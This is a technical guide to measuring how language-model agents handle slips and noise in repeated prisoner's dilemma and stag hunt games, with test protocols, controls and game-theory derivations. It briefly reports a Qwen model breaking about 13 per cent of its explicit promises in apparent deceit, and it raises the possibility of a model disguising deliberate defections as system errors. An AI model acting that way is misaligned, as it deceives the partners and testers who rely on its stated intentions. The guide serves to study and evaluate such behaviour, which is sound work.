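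Models can also misread the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the numbers are penalties. If both players choose Option B, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both choose Option A, each gets 6. If one chooses A and the other B, the first gets 0 and the second gets 10, so Option A is the defection. But if a model reads the same numbers as rewards, it faces another prisoner's dilemma in which Option B is the defection, and the tester will record its defections as cooperation. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easy, because they call the numbers penalties and then tell the model to maximise its reward.

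*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used the same penalties, reports a suspected misreading of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were a tenth of their usual size. Models can misread instructions too. In the later study, Qwen3 235B cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told "You are cooperative" and 80 per cent when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think it may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogator in the story.

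Some models also favour particular labels. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often held accurate beliefs about a game but acted on them poorly, partly because they were biased towards certain action letters.

Finally, the tester's software can record a move that the model never made. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), if the software cannot interpret a reply, it asks once more and records a defection if that also fails. Han and colleagues allow two more attempts before doing the same. They point out that this can only lower the measured cooperation rate, which is a reasonable defence in a study of cooperation rates, but in a test of recovery one false defection can set off retaliation. They limit such replacements to 2 per cent of decisions, and at that rate two agents have a 33 per cent chance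 of at least one in ten rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the only model they could check fully, and none of its 40,000 decisions needed a second attempt.

### Telling a slip from a decision

Random sampling of the next token can produce both slips and a deliberately mixed strategy such as generous tit-for-tat, which needs a source of randomness. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after a partner's defection, which is close to generous tit-for-tat. But the prompt asked for one letter and no explanation, so the answers don't show whether this cooperation was a strategy or a series of slips. To distinguish them, the tester has to ask the model for its plan.

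| Cause of an unexpected move | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Run the same prompt many times and read the reasoning before each move | Rare departures from the plan, spread across all wordings |
| Mixed strategy | Ask for the rule beforehand, with any probabilities | The share of each move matches the stated probabilities |
| Sensitivity to wording | Paraphrase the prompt | Departures cluster in a few wordings |
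| Misread payoffs or labels | Ask what each pair of moves pays, and swap the labels | Wrong answers, or a choice that follows the label |
| Planned defection at the end | Remove the announced last round | The defection disappears |
| Wrongly parsed answer | Read the raw reply | The reply does not contain the recorded move |

A model's reasoning can also reveal that it planned to defect at the end of a game. In the games run by Affonso, the Gemini 3 models often mentioned "trust" and "reputation" up to round 9 and switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10.

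The plan should be private, because a message to the partner may be a lie. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes games in which models contributed tokens to a group. A Qwen model broke 13.3 per cent of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. It had contributed nothing in games without communication, so deceit is more likely than accident. People do not always do what they announce either. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2. They almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

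### Resampling the next move

The most direct way to estimate a slip rate is to hold the situation constant and ask for the next move many times.

1. Write a history, such as five rounds of mutual cooperation, and put it in the prompt exactly as the model would see it in a game.
2. Ask the model privately what it plans to do next and after each possible outcome. Run some trials without this question too, because it may change the move.
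3. Request the next move several hundred times, with the temperature and other settings that the agent will have in use. Keep every raw reply.
4. Count the moves that depart from the plan and calculate a confidence interval.
5. Repeat with other histories, including some with defections by each side, and with several paraphrases and swapped labels.

Measuring a low slip rate takes many trials. Pal and colleagues ran 50 for each situation, and a model with a 1 per cent slip rate has a 61 per cent chance of making no slip in that many. Even if all 50 trials give the same move, the 95 per cent upper limit on the slip rate is 5.8 per cent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had defected and the other player had cooperated, it cooperated next in one of 50 trials, and the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. It takes 299 trials without a slip to show with 95 per cent confidence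 that the slip rate is below 1 per cent.

These limits apply only to the prompt tested. Suppose a tester runs ten paraphrases of it 300 times each and finds 30 departures, or 1 per cent. If the departures are random slips, each paraphrase should produce about three, and more than eight from any one would be very unlikely. If 28 come from one paraphrase, the model interprets that wording differently, and the 1 per cent average describes neither that paraphrase, at about 9 per cent, nor the other nine, at under 0.1 per cent.

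Cooperation rates can differ between wordings of a prompt by far more than any plausible slip rate. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. When Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rates changed by only 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points when they repeated four of the conditions.

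Resampling is cheap when replies are short. Testing four histories in ten paraphrases, with 300 runs of each, takes 12,000 requests. Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 per model for 40,000 decisions, so 12,000 would cost about $1 to $20. Models that reason at length cost more. For those, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes an alternative to repeated sampling, which is to estimate the probability of defection after each sentence of the reasoning. That could also show where in the reasoning a model departed from its plan.

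### Error rates implied by played games

Han and colleagues estimated error rates from finished games instead. Their study first appeared in January 2026, and the revised version uses games collected in August and September. Each of six models played ten-round games against itself at temperature 1. For each player, the researchers counted the rounds that broke each of four rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift) and kept the lowest count. Dividing the average of these lowest counts by ten gives an implied error rate per round.

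| Model | Rounds in ten that break the nearest rule | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.12 | 0.212 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.07 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 0.108 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.03 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.74 | 0.074 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.73 | 0.073 |

Han and colleagues warn against reading these figures as slip rates. The figures also reflect sensitivity to the prompt, reasoning about the end of the game and the other differences in behaviour that the study documents. If they were slip rates, two copies of even the steadiest model would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one slip in ten rounds.

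The prompts announced that the game would last ten rounds, so a player could cooperate with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and deliberately defect in the last. This would break the nearest rule once and give an implied error rate of 10 per cent, although the player never slipped. Qwen3's implied rate also rose with the payoff scale, from 2.7 per cent with the smallest penalties to 11.4 per cent with the largest, and random slips alone would not explain that increase.

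The method can also miss errors, because it picks the best-fitting rule after the game. If a tit-for-tat player's partner defects once, and the player means to retaliate but cooperates by accident, its record shows ten cooperations and perfectly matches the rule "always cooperate". Nor does a low estimated error rate show that a model understood the game. Qwen3 had one of the lowest rates, but of all the models it responded most strongly in the wrong direction to its persona instruction.

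### Strategy classifiers under noise

A classifier learns to assign cases to categories, in this case games to strategies. In December 2025, Huynh and colleagues trained several classifiers on artificial games played by the same four rules, either without errors or with 5 per cent execution noise. Two simpler types were more than 90 per cent accurate on games without errors but less accurate on noisy ones. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the moves in order, remained about 94 per cent accurate. They then applied the LSTM to games between language models and analysed only those in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

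Han and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested a newer LSTM at higher error rates. Its accuracy was 98.5 per cent on a mixture of clean games and games with 5 per cent noise, 93.6 per cent at 10 per cent noise and 81.1 per cent at 20 per cent. The implied error rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano are above 20 per cent, slightly outside the tested range.

All these scores come from games in which the player was using one of the four rules. Like strategy frequency estimation, a classifier can find only the rules on its list, so it gives any other player the closest available label. Han and colleagues found that no rule fitted exactly in 94.6 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat and 97.1 per cent of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. That casts doubt on some of the 2025 results, such as the finding that Llama 3.1 405B used win-stay, lose-shift in 46.5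 per cent of the games analysed. The confidence filter helps to identify strategies but would bias an estimate of error rates, because it tends to drop the most erratic games.

### Models that hardly vary

Some models show little variation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports on five small open models that played for 100 rounds. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, both with a fixed partner and when told that its partner would change. Gemma 7B and Falcon 7B cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time. Phi Mini varied most, cooperating 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones, and Llama 3.1 8B varied moderately.

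A hundred rounds without a defection are compatible with a slip rate of up to about 3 per cent. The software also repeated the question until it received a valid letter, so unusable answers were not recorded. The prompt for Phi and Llama included the phrase "may use a mixed strategy" and asked for one letter, so we cannot tell how much of their variation was intended.

Among larger models, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, and it almost never defected first when there was no chat. This suggests that it rarely defected by accident there, though the result does not separate accidental defections from deliberate ones.

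### How a model treats its own slip

After a model defects by mistake, its next move depends on how it responds to its own defection. In the answers Pal and colleagues elicited, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated far more often after defecting against a cooperator than after a partner had defected against them, as if making amends. But a real slip usually follows a run of cooperation, and Claude Sonnet 4 no longer showed this pattern when the prompt included an earlier round of mutual cooperation.

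Results from games the models played suggest instead that one accidental defection makes another more likely. Han and colleagues found that all their models responded more strongly to their own last move than to their partner's. By their definitions, this means that the models were less likely to cooperate after exploiting a partner than after being exploited. The difference was 5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 14 for GPT-5.4 Nano, 40 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 50 for Grok 4.20 and 84 for Qwen3.

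However, the games mix players with cooperative and selfish instructions, and this mix alone can produce such a gap. A player who always defects never cooperates after exploiting someone, and a player who always cooperates still cooperates after being exploited. If a tester pools the two, the difference is 100 points, although neither player responds to its own moves. Qwen3 comes close to this case, because it cooperated under one instruction and defected under the other.

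Neither study shows whether a model can recognise its own slip. Pal and colleagues' prompt only states what "you chose", and a model that no longer has its earlier reasoning in the prompt has no record of having intended something else. A tester can measure how much the missing reasoning matters by inserting one defection by the model into an otherwise cooperative history, including the original reasoning in half of the runs, and resampling the next move.

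## Adding errors to a test on purpose

A model's own mistakes are too rare, and too hard to distinguish from deliberate choices, to be used to test recovery. Testers therefore add errors. After the model chooses, the software changes what happens next, either at a known rate or in a chosen round. The tester then knows which defections were accidents, but must make several design choices that affect how to interpret the results.

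### What to change

*Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (2026) describes a simulator for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with five kinds of disturbance. The simulator can invert an agent's intended move, shrink all payoffs, raise the temptation payoff, erase an agent's memory of the game, or let an agent see its opponent's intended move. Each disturbance has its own probability, so a tester can turn on one at a time and know which one caused a change in behaviour.

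The simplest way to add an error is to invert the **executed move**. Both players see the same history and are scored on it, so the calculations for fixed rules apply directly. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) inverted 10 per cent of moves in a tournament.

Inverting the reported move creates perception errors, but players can detect them if their points don't match the report. If the software tells a player that its partner defected and then gives it the 3 points for mutual cooperation, the player can work out that the report was false. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran an experiment with people in which one report in ten was wrong. They avoided this problem by paying players according to their own move and the report they received. A player who cooperated earned 46 points after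 a report of cooperation and 8 after a report of defection, whatever the partner had done.

A tester can also falsify the **payoff report**. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, who occasionally manipulated the payoff numbers. Players colluded less when the experimenters never revealed the manipulation than when they revealed it afterwards. Inverting executed moves is the best choice for a first test of recovery, because a false payoff leaves the model with two records that disagree, and the model may react to the contradiction.

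### Whose move, and when

Adding errors only to the partner's moves tests how the model responds to other players' accidents. Adding them only to the model's moves tests whether it accepts punishment for its own accidents. Errors on both sides are more realistic, but they make the two abilities harder to measure separately.

Random errors also repair some of the damage they cause. If two tit-for-tat players are alternating defections at an error rate of 5 per cent, they have about a 20 per cent chance of returning to mutual cooperation within five rounds, purely because another error turns an intended defection into cooperation. A tester could mistake this accidental recovery for forgiveness.

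A single scheduled error gives every game the same number of rounds before and after it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used perturbations to study agents built on Gemini Pro. They modelled each agent's choices with a weight on the other players' payoffs, and this weight fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent departed from cooperation. Frequent random errors would have made this sudden drop harder to see.

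A good test needs both a scheduled error, to identify how the model responds, and random errors, to check whether that response stays the same when several errors occur in a row.

### The error rate

A higher error rate produces more errors to study but also changes the players' incentives. The table uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and assumes that errors can turn either player's cooperation into defection or defection into cooperation. The last column gives the lowest continuation probability at which two players can sustain cooperation with the version of grim trigger in which either player's defection ends cooperation.

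| Error rate | Average errors in 20 rounds | Chance of no error in 20 rounds | Average points when both mean to cooperate | Gain from one deliberate defection | Lowest δ for grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 2 | 13% | 2.95 | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 4 | 1% | 2.89 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 8 | under 0.1% | 2.76 | 1.08 | 0.85 |

As errors become more common, a player gains less by defecting once, but cooperation also becomes harder to sustain because punishment depends less on what a player meant to do. At a 20 per cent error rate and a continuation probability of 0.8, grim trigger no longer supports cooperation, so a model that defects may be playing well.

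The model's own slips add to the imposed errors. If the software flips a share a of moves and the model slips at a rate s, the combined rate is a + s − 2as. With 5 per cent flips and 2 per cent slips, that is 6.8 per cent. Han and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between fixed rules and their two least regular models would need an error rate of about 20 per cent instead of the usual 5. That higher rate includes deliberate choices, so a slip rate measured by resampling is a better value for s.

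Testing at a single error rate is not enough. Cooperation between two of Mahadew and Shock's learning programs collapsed as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, so a test at either rate alone would have missed the change. It is reasonable to start at 5 per cent and then test at 10 and 15 per cent.

### What the agents know

If testers tell a model the error rate, they can compare its play with that of the human players in the Harvard experiment, who knew the rate, and calculate how much forgiveness the evidence justified. Withholding the rate is closer to many real deployments, where nobody tells an agent how often a partner's uploads fail.

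A notice that errors may occur can change behaviour by itself. Being told that "moves sometimes go wrong" may make a model more patient, or more likely to defect on purpose because the defection could pass as an error. To separate the effect of the notice from that of the errors, a tester needs games with the notice and no errors. The notice should be worded so that it is still true in those games, for example as "a chance of no more than 5 per cent".

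The tester must also decide whether to tell a player about its own errors. A player who knows that its move went wrong can recognise the partner's retaliation as deserved, as contrite tit-for-tat requires. If a language model's prompt contains its earlier reply, "cooperate", and a history that lists the move as a defection, the prompt contradicts itself. A person in a laboratory experiment might miss the same contradiction because they had forgotten their choice. The tester can mark the change in the history or leave out the earlier replies.

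Also showing a model its partner's intentions can help explain why it fails to recover from errors. People cooperated about as much when errors occurred but intentions were visible as when there were no errors. If a model recovers only when it can see intentions, it probably has trouble recognizing accidents, but if it retaliates even when it can see that an action was an accident, it has a different problem.

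### The last round

Telling agents which round is last gives them a reason to defect that is unrelated to errors, but leaving the number of rounds out of the prompt does not solve the problem. When Yao and colleagues left it out, their agents behaved as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play, and their behavior depended heavily on the model.

The alternative is to state a continuation probability, draw the game lengths in advance and use the same lengths for every condition. A tester should look at the drawn lengths before using them. The twelve main games planned for the Harvard experiments lasted 8, 7, 10, 7, 8, 9, 5, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 8 rounds. With a continuation probability of 7/8, about 41 per cent of games should end within four rounds, but none of these did. Fudenberg and colleagues noticed that short games were missing and checked that this had not affected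 how players behaved late in a game.

Guaranteeing a minimum length gives more room for a scheduled error and its consequences. The tester can promise, say, 20 rounds and a continuation probability after that, so that players never know that a scored round is the last. To check whether the ending affects play, the tester can record the round in which each player first defects, as *SODE* (2026) does. First defections that cluster near round 20 suggest that the model's choices depend on how soon the game might end.

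### Controls

The most important control is a **noiseless arm**, a set of games with the same prompt and partners but no added errors. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether a model stopped cooperating because of an error or would have stopped anyway. Aoyagi and colleagues also gave players in their noiseless arm random payoffs with the same odds as in the noisy arms. When both players cooperated, each received 46 points with 90 per cent probability and 8 otherwise. The arms therefore had the same expected payoffs and risk, and differed only in the information players had.

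Every model should also face the same error sequence. Before the first game, the tester draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each player in each round and saves the list. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the software flips every move whose number is below 0.05. Raising the rate to 10 per cent with the same list keeps all the earlier errors and adds new ones. Errors fall in the same places for every model, but their effects can differ, because a flip turns intended cooperation into defection and vice versa.

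**Scripted partners** make the comparison even fairer. Affonso used 13 of them so that every model faced the same fixed rules. However, a script's name doesn't fully specify its rules. Affonso's generous tit-for-tat forgives 10 per cent of defections rather than one in three, so two such players retaliate for much longer after an accident. Models also need to play against copies of themselves, because success with a script is weak evidence of success with a copy.

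The prompt and the layout of the history should stay the same in every arm. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested four models against tit-for-tat and three other fixed policies. It also randomised the order in which it queried two agents, so that neither always went first.

Finally, the software should separately log each player's intended move, the executed move and the move that the other player observed. It should also log the points, the full prompt and the raw reply. A single column of moves makes it impossible to tell deliberate retaliation from an accident.

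### A worked case: corrupted reports in a stag hunt

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London, shows why the separate logs matter. In it, groups of language models play a stag hunt, where each agent chooses Stag (cooperate) or Hare. Hare always earns 2 points. Stag earns 4 if at least M of the N agents choose it, and otherwise 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains nothing by switching to Hare when the group is succeeding.

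The agents moved in a fixed order, and each saw the public reports of the agents before it. At the start of a game, the software picked some agents at random as "corrupted" and told nobody. Whenever a corrupted agent made a choice, the software replaced it with the opposite one and had the same model write a new one-sentence justification. The altered move appeared in the transcript and counted toward the points. The researchers kept the original choice for analysis.

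They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, in games of one, two or four rounds. The main results come from groups of five that needed three Stags. With one corrupted agent, groups succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time, whether judged by the original choices or the public moves. With four corrupted agents, success fell to 77.8 per cent by the original choices and 12.3 per cent by the public moves.

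Someone who saw only the public moves would conclude that trust had collapsed. Most of the fall is arithmetic, as the next table shows.

| Corrupted agents out of five | Public Stags if all choose Stag | Public Stags if all choose Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (succeeds) | 1 (fails) |
| 2 | 3 (succeeds) | 2 (fails) |
| 3 | 2 (fails) | 3 (succeeds) |
| 4 | 1 (fails) | 4 (succeeds) |

A group that always chooses Stag fails whenever three or more agents are corrupted. With four corrupted agents, a group can succeed only if at least two of them choose Hare, so the 12.3 per cent of successes came from groups in which some agents had given up on Stag. A higher public success rate could therefore mean less willingness to cooperate.

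Liu and colleagues split the points in the same way. With four corrupted agents, honest agents earned 1.44 points a turn, but would have earned 3.03 if the software had carried out everyone's original choices. The changed choices directly caused that 1.59-point loss. The remaining 0.97-point shortfall from the maximum of 4 combines the effects of distrust and any mistakes the models would have made without corruption.

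An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when all earlier reports were of Stag than when none were. This is a correlation within the games, and Liu and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the reports caused the choices.

Liu and colleagues ran no matching games without corruption for groups of three and five, so their main results have no clean baseline. Their software always changed the report and the executed move together. Separating the two effects would require games in which the report is false but the agent's chosen move is carried out, which they leave to future work. The prompt also asked agents to consider "whether you trust them", which may have encouraged suspicion before any report was false.

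Inverting a corrupted agent's every choice also differs from ordinary noise because, with one corrupted agent in five, a fifth of all moves are wrong but they all come from the same agent. For three of the models, the researchers also gave corrupted agents random public moves. In matched games, public success in the first round was 82 per cent with random moves and 61 per cent with inverted ones, but the difference had disappeared by the third round.

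### A protocol with numbers

The following test uses one scheduled error, random errors and the controls above. It uses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model reads these rules, with J as the cooperative choice in half of the games and K in the other half:

> In each round, you and another player each choose J or K at the same time. If you both choose J, you each get 3 points. If you both choose K, you each get 1. If one chooses J and the other K, the one who chose J gets 0 and the other gets 5. The game lasts at least 20 rounds. After round 20 and every later round, there is an 80 per cent chance of another round. Answer with J or K only.

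The notice, where an arm includes it, reads:

> In each round, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the system carries out the opposite of a player's choice. You will learn when this happens to your own choice, but not when it happens to the other player's.

| Arm | Added errors | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | No |
| Notice only | None | Yes |
| Partner slips | Partner's move in round 6 becomes a defection | Yes |
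| Partner slips, unannounced | The same | No |
| Model slips | Model's move in round 6 becomes a defection | Yes |
| Random errors | 5% of each player's moves, in both directions | Yes |

1. Draw the game lengths and the random numbers for the errors, and save both before contacting any model.
2. Run all six arms with a scripted tit-for-tat partner that responds to executed moves. Run five with a copy of the model, because "partner slips" and "model slips" are then the same game. Run the notice-only arm once more with a partner that always defects.
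3. In each round, send the rules and a complete record of executed moves and points as a new request. In arms with the notice, mark any of the model's own moves that the system changed.
4. If the reply is not a valid letter, ask again up to twice. If that fails, void the game and count it. Never record a defection instead.
5. If the player due to slip in round 6 already meant to defect, leave the move alone and report how often this happened.
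6. Play 100 games in each of the 12 conditions and score rounds 1 to 20. The number of games a tester finally needs depends on the measure of recovery.

Games last 24 rounds on average, so the whole test takes about 40,800 requests per model. That is close to the number in Han and colleagues' study, but the longer games here need longer prompts, which cost more.

Before testing a model, the tester should run fixed rules through the same software. The table shows what each rule should score over 20 rounds against the tit-for-tat partner when the only error is the one in round 6.

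| Rule in the model's place | Points if the partner slips | Points if the model slips |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 57 | 59 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 57 | 59 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 55.1 on average | 57.3 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 50 | 59 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50 | 55 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 45 | 45 |
| Grim trigger | 33 | 34 |

No strategy scores higher here than always cooperating, so the protocol includes a partner that always defects. Over 20 rounds against that partner, a player that always cooperates earns 0 points, one using tit-for-two-tats earns 18 and one using tit-for-tat earns 19.

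Two extensions are worth running. One repeats the random-error arm at error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, with the same saved numbers and a corrected notice. The other adds a sentence telling the model to maximise its points, an instruction that turned several models into defectors in Pal and colleagues' trials.

### Failures and their symptoms

Most failures in a noisy test come from the software or the prompt, and they can look like a model's behaviour.

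| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes the notice as a hint to exploit | More defections in the notice-only arm than in the clean arm | Read the reasoning for remarks that the partner will blame the system |
| A flip changes the points but not the displayed history | The record shows mutual cooperation and 0 points | Recalculate the points from the moves in each prompt |
| The scripted partner responds to intended moves | It never retaliates after the model's slip, and tit-for-tat in the model's place scores 62 instead of 55 | Run the fixed rules first |
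| Repeated requests use up random numbers | Errors fall in different rounds for different models | Compare the error logs game by game |
| The software counts invalid replies as defections | Defections appear in the log without an intended move | Compare the raw replies with the log |
| The software flips moves twice or not at all | In 100 games with random errors, far more or fewer than 200 flips in 4,000 moves | Investigate any count outside 173 to 227 |
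| The prompt keeps the model's old replies but not the reason for a changed move | The reasoning mentions an inconsistent record | Mark the change or remove the old replies |

If a model takes the notice as a hint, the result is still valid, because an agent in use might read a similar warning the same way. The tester should report the two arms separately. If the model defects more under the notice before any error has occurred, its later defections are weak evidence of how it handles accidents.

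## When two agents record different histories

In the protocol above, both players read the same official record of the game. Deployed agents often have no shared record. Each keeps its own log, notes or summary, and these can differ about a move without either agent knowing. A misread action is therefore harder to repair than a slip both agents can see, and some rules that repair slips well don't work for misread actions.

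### One mistake under three kinds of monitoring

Game theorists use "monitoring" for what players can see of each other's moves. Under **perfect monitoring**, each player sees the other's actual move. Under **imperfect public monitoring**, both players see the same signals, which may be wrong. Under **private monitoring**, each player sees only its own signal about the other.

Suppose supplier B delivers everything to customer A in round 3.

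| Monitoring | The count in round 3 | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Both watch it, and it is right | B cooperated | A knows that B cooperated |
| Imperfect public | A shared report wrongly shows half the crates missing | B may have defected | A has seen a report of a defection |
| Private | A's clerk misreads the count, and B never hears of it | B may have defected | A probably knows that B cooperated |

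In the public case, B knows that it delivered but also knows what the report shows. If both players apply contrite tit-for-tat to the shared report, B accepts one round of punishment and cooperation returns in round 5, just as it does after a visible slip.

In the private case, B does not know that A has recorded it as defecting. The next table shows how two contrite players act from the misreading onward, assuming no further errors.

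| Round | A plays | B plays | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 4 | D | C | A punished B, who accepted it | A defected without cause |
| 5 | C | D | B defected without cause | B punished A, who accepted it |
| 6 | D | C | A punished B, who accepted it | A defected without cause |

According to its own record, each agent is only punishing the other, which keeps restarting the conflict. Neither agent's record shows that it did anything wrong, so neither has a reason to be contrite.

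If misreadings are the only errors, an agent playing contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it has recorded a provocation, so it is always in good standing by its own record. It therefore treats every defection it sees as unprovoked and defects in return, making the same moves as plain tit-for-tat. Its long-run average falls to 2.25 points a round, compared with 2.90 when 5 per cent of moves are visible slips.

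The other rules give different results. The averages below are calculated from the moves actually made by two copies of the same rule in a long game with 5 per cent misreadings and no slips.

| Rule | Cooperation after one visible slip | Cooperation after one private misreading | Average, 5% misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | Returns in the next round | Never breaks | Almost 3 |
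| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | Returns after 3 rounds on average | Returns after 3 rounds on average | 2.91 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Returns after 2 rounds | Returns after 3 rounds | 2.78 |
| Tit-for-tat | Needs another error | Needs another error | 2.25 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Returns after 2 rounds | Needs another error | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | Never returns | Never returns | 1.00 |

Generosity works because a player can forgive without knowing who is to blame. But misreadings also reduce how often a player can safely forgive. Players miss some defections and punish some cooperation, so a partner's conduct makes less difference to how it is treated. The highest safe probability of forgiving a defection becomes 1 − (T − R)/[δ(1 − 2ε)(R − S)]. With a continuation probability of 0.9, that is 26 per cent without errors and 18 per cent when players misread one move in twenty. At 18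 per cent, two generous players average 2.82 points instead of 2.91.

### Why strict punishment breaks down

A rule such as grim trigger works only if players are willing to carry out the punishment. Aoyagi and colleagues explain why players may be unwilling to do so under private monitoring.

Suppose both players use grim trigger and cooperate in round 1, but A receives a signal that B defected. A knows that B's rule calls for cooperation in round 1, so the signal must be false. A's prior that B cooperated is 100 per cent, and under Bayes' rule no single observation can change it. B has probably seen A cooperate and is ready to keep cooperating.

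With a 5 per cent misreading rate and δ = 0.9, A can expect another 14.0 points if it obeys the rule and defects for ever, or 20.7 if it ignores the signal and follows the rule from then on. So A should ignore the signal, and B would do the same in A's place. But if both ignore a defection in round 1, nothing deters either of them from defecting then.

Public monitoring avoids this problem even though the signal is just as unreliable. Both players see the bad report, so each expects the other to start punishing, and defection is then the best reply. This holds even if the report is false, because each player knows what the other saw.

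Permanent punishment works poorly when players' records can differ. *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) showed that if players are patient enough, any equilibrium in trigger strategies, which never return to cooperation, gives them little more than mutual defection would. Nearly public records don't automatically solve the problem. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, by Mailath and Morris, found that essentially the only behaviour that keeps players coordinated in such games has bounded recall, meaning it depends on a fixed number of recent rounds. A disagreement about round 3 therefore eventually stops affecting play. An AI agent that keeps every supposed offence by its partner in its notes doesn't have this protection.

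### A strategy that makes beliefs irrelevant

Players don't need to guess what the other saw if their strategies form a **belief-free equilibrium**, in which each player's strategy remains a best reply even if that player secretly learns the other's private history. Piccione's *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (2002) and Ely and Välimäki's *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999) use this idea to show that patient players can sustain cooperation when private signals are accurate enough.

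The trick is to randomise so that the partner earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, describe Ely and Välimäki's strategy as a variant of tit-for-tat:

- Begin by cooperating.
- While cooperating, switch to defection with probability α after seeing a defection.
- While defecting, switch back with probability β after seeing a cooperation.
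- Otherwise repeat the last move.

With the usual payoffs, a 5 per cent misreading rate and δ = 0.9, we can work out the two probabilities by hand. V_C is the partner's expected points from now on when the player is about to cooperate, V_D is the same quantity when the player is about to defect, and Δ is the difference between them.

If the player is about to cooperate, the partner's two options are worth

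- cooperate: 3 + δ(V_C − 0.05αΔ)
- defect: 5 + δ(V_C − 0.95αΔ)

These are equal when 0.9δαΔ = 2. If the player is about to defect, the options are worth

- cooperate: 0 + δ(V_D + 0.95βΔ)
- defect: 1 + δ(V_D + 0.05βΔ)

These are equal when 0.9δβΔ = 1. Substituting the two conditions into the values gives V_C = 28.9 and V_D = 10.6, so Δ is 18.3, α is 13.5 per cent and β is 6.7 per cent. While it is cooperating, a player using this strategy ignores about 87 per cent of the defections it sees, but once it starts defecting it is slow to stop.

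The partner now expects 28.9 points over a game that lasts ten rounds on average, or 2.89 a round, whatever it does. So it has no reason to deviate from any plan, including this same strategy. At this error rate, suitable probabilities exist whenever δ is at least 0.55.

The same indifference makes the equilibrium fragile. A partner that always defects also earns 2.89 a round against the strategy, as much as any other partner. Against a permanent defector, another defector earns 1 a round, while a player using the strategy earns 0.53. Defectors therefore spread. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proved that in the prisoner's dilemma every belief-free equilibrium except permanent defection is vulnerable to this kind of takeover.

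The probabilities also depend on the exact value of δ. α would have to be 30 per cent at δ = 0.8 and 6 per cent at δ = 0.95. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) required a strategy to be optimal for all sufficiently high values of δ. When the players' private signals are independent of each other, only permanent defection meets this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma.

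The strategy also recovers poorly. If one player has begun to defect and the other is still cooperating, the pair is about twice as likely to move next to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. In a very long game, both would defect in about 78 per cent of rounds. The average of 2.89 is high only because most games end before defection becomes that common. The strategy therefore proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but testers should not use it as a standard for models to meet.

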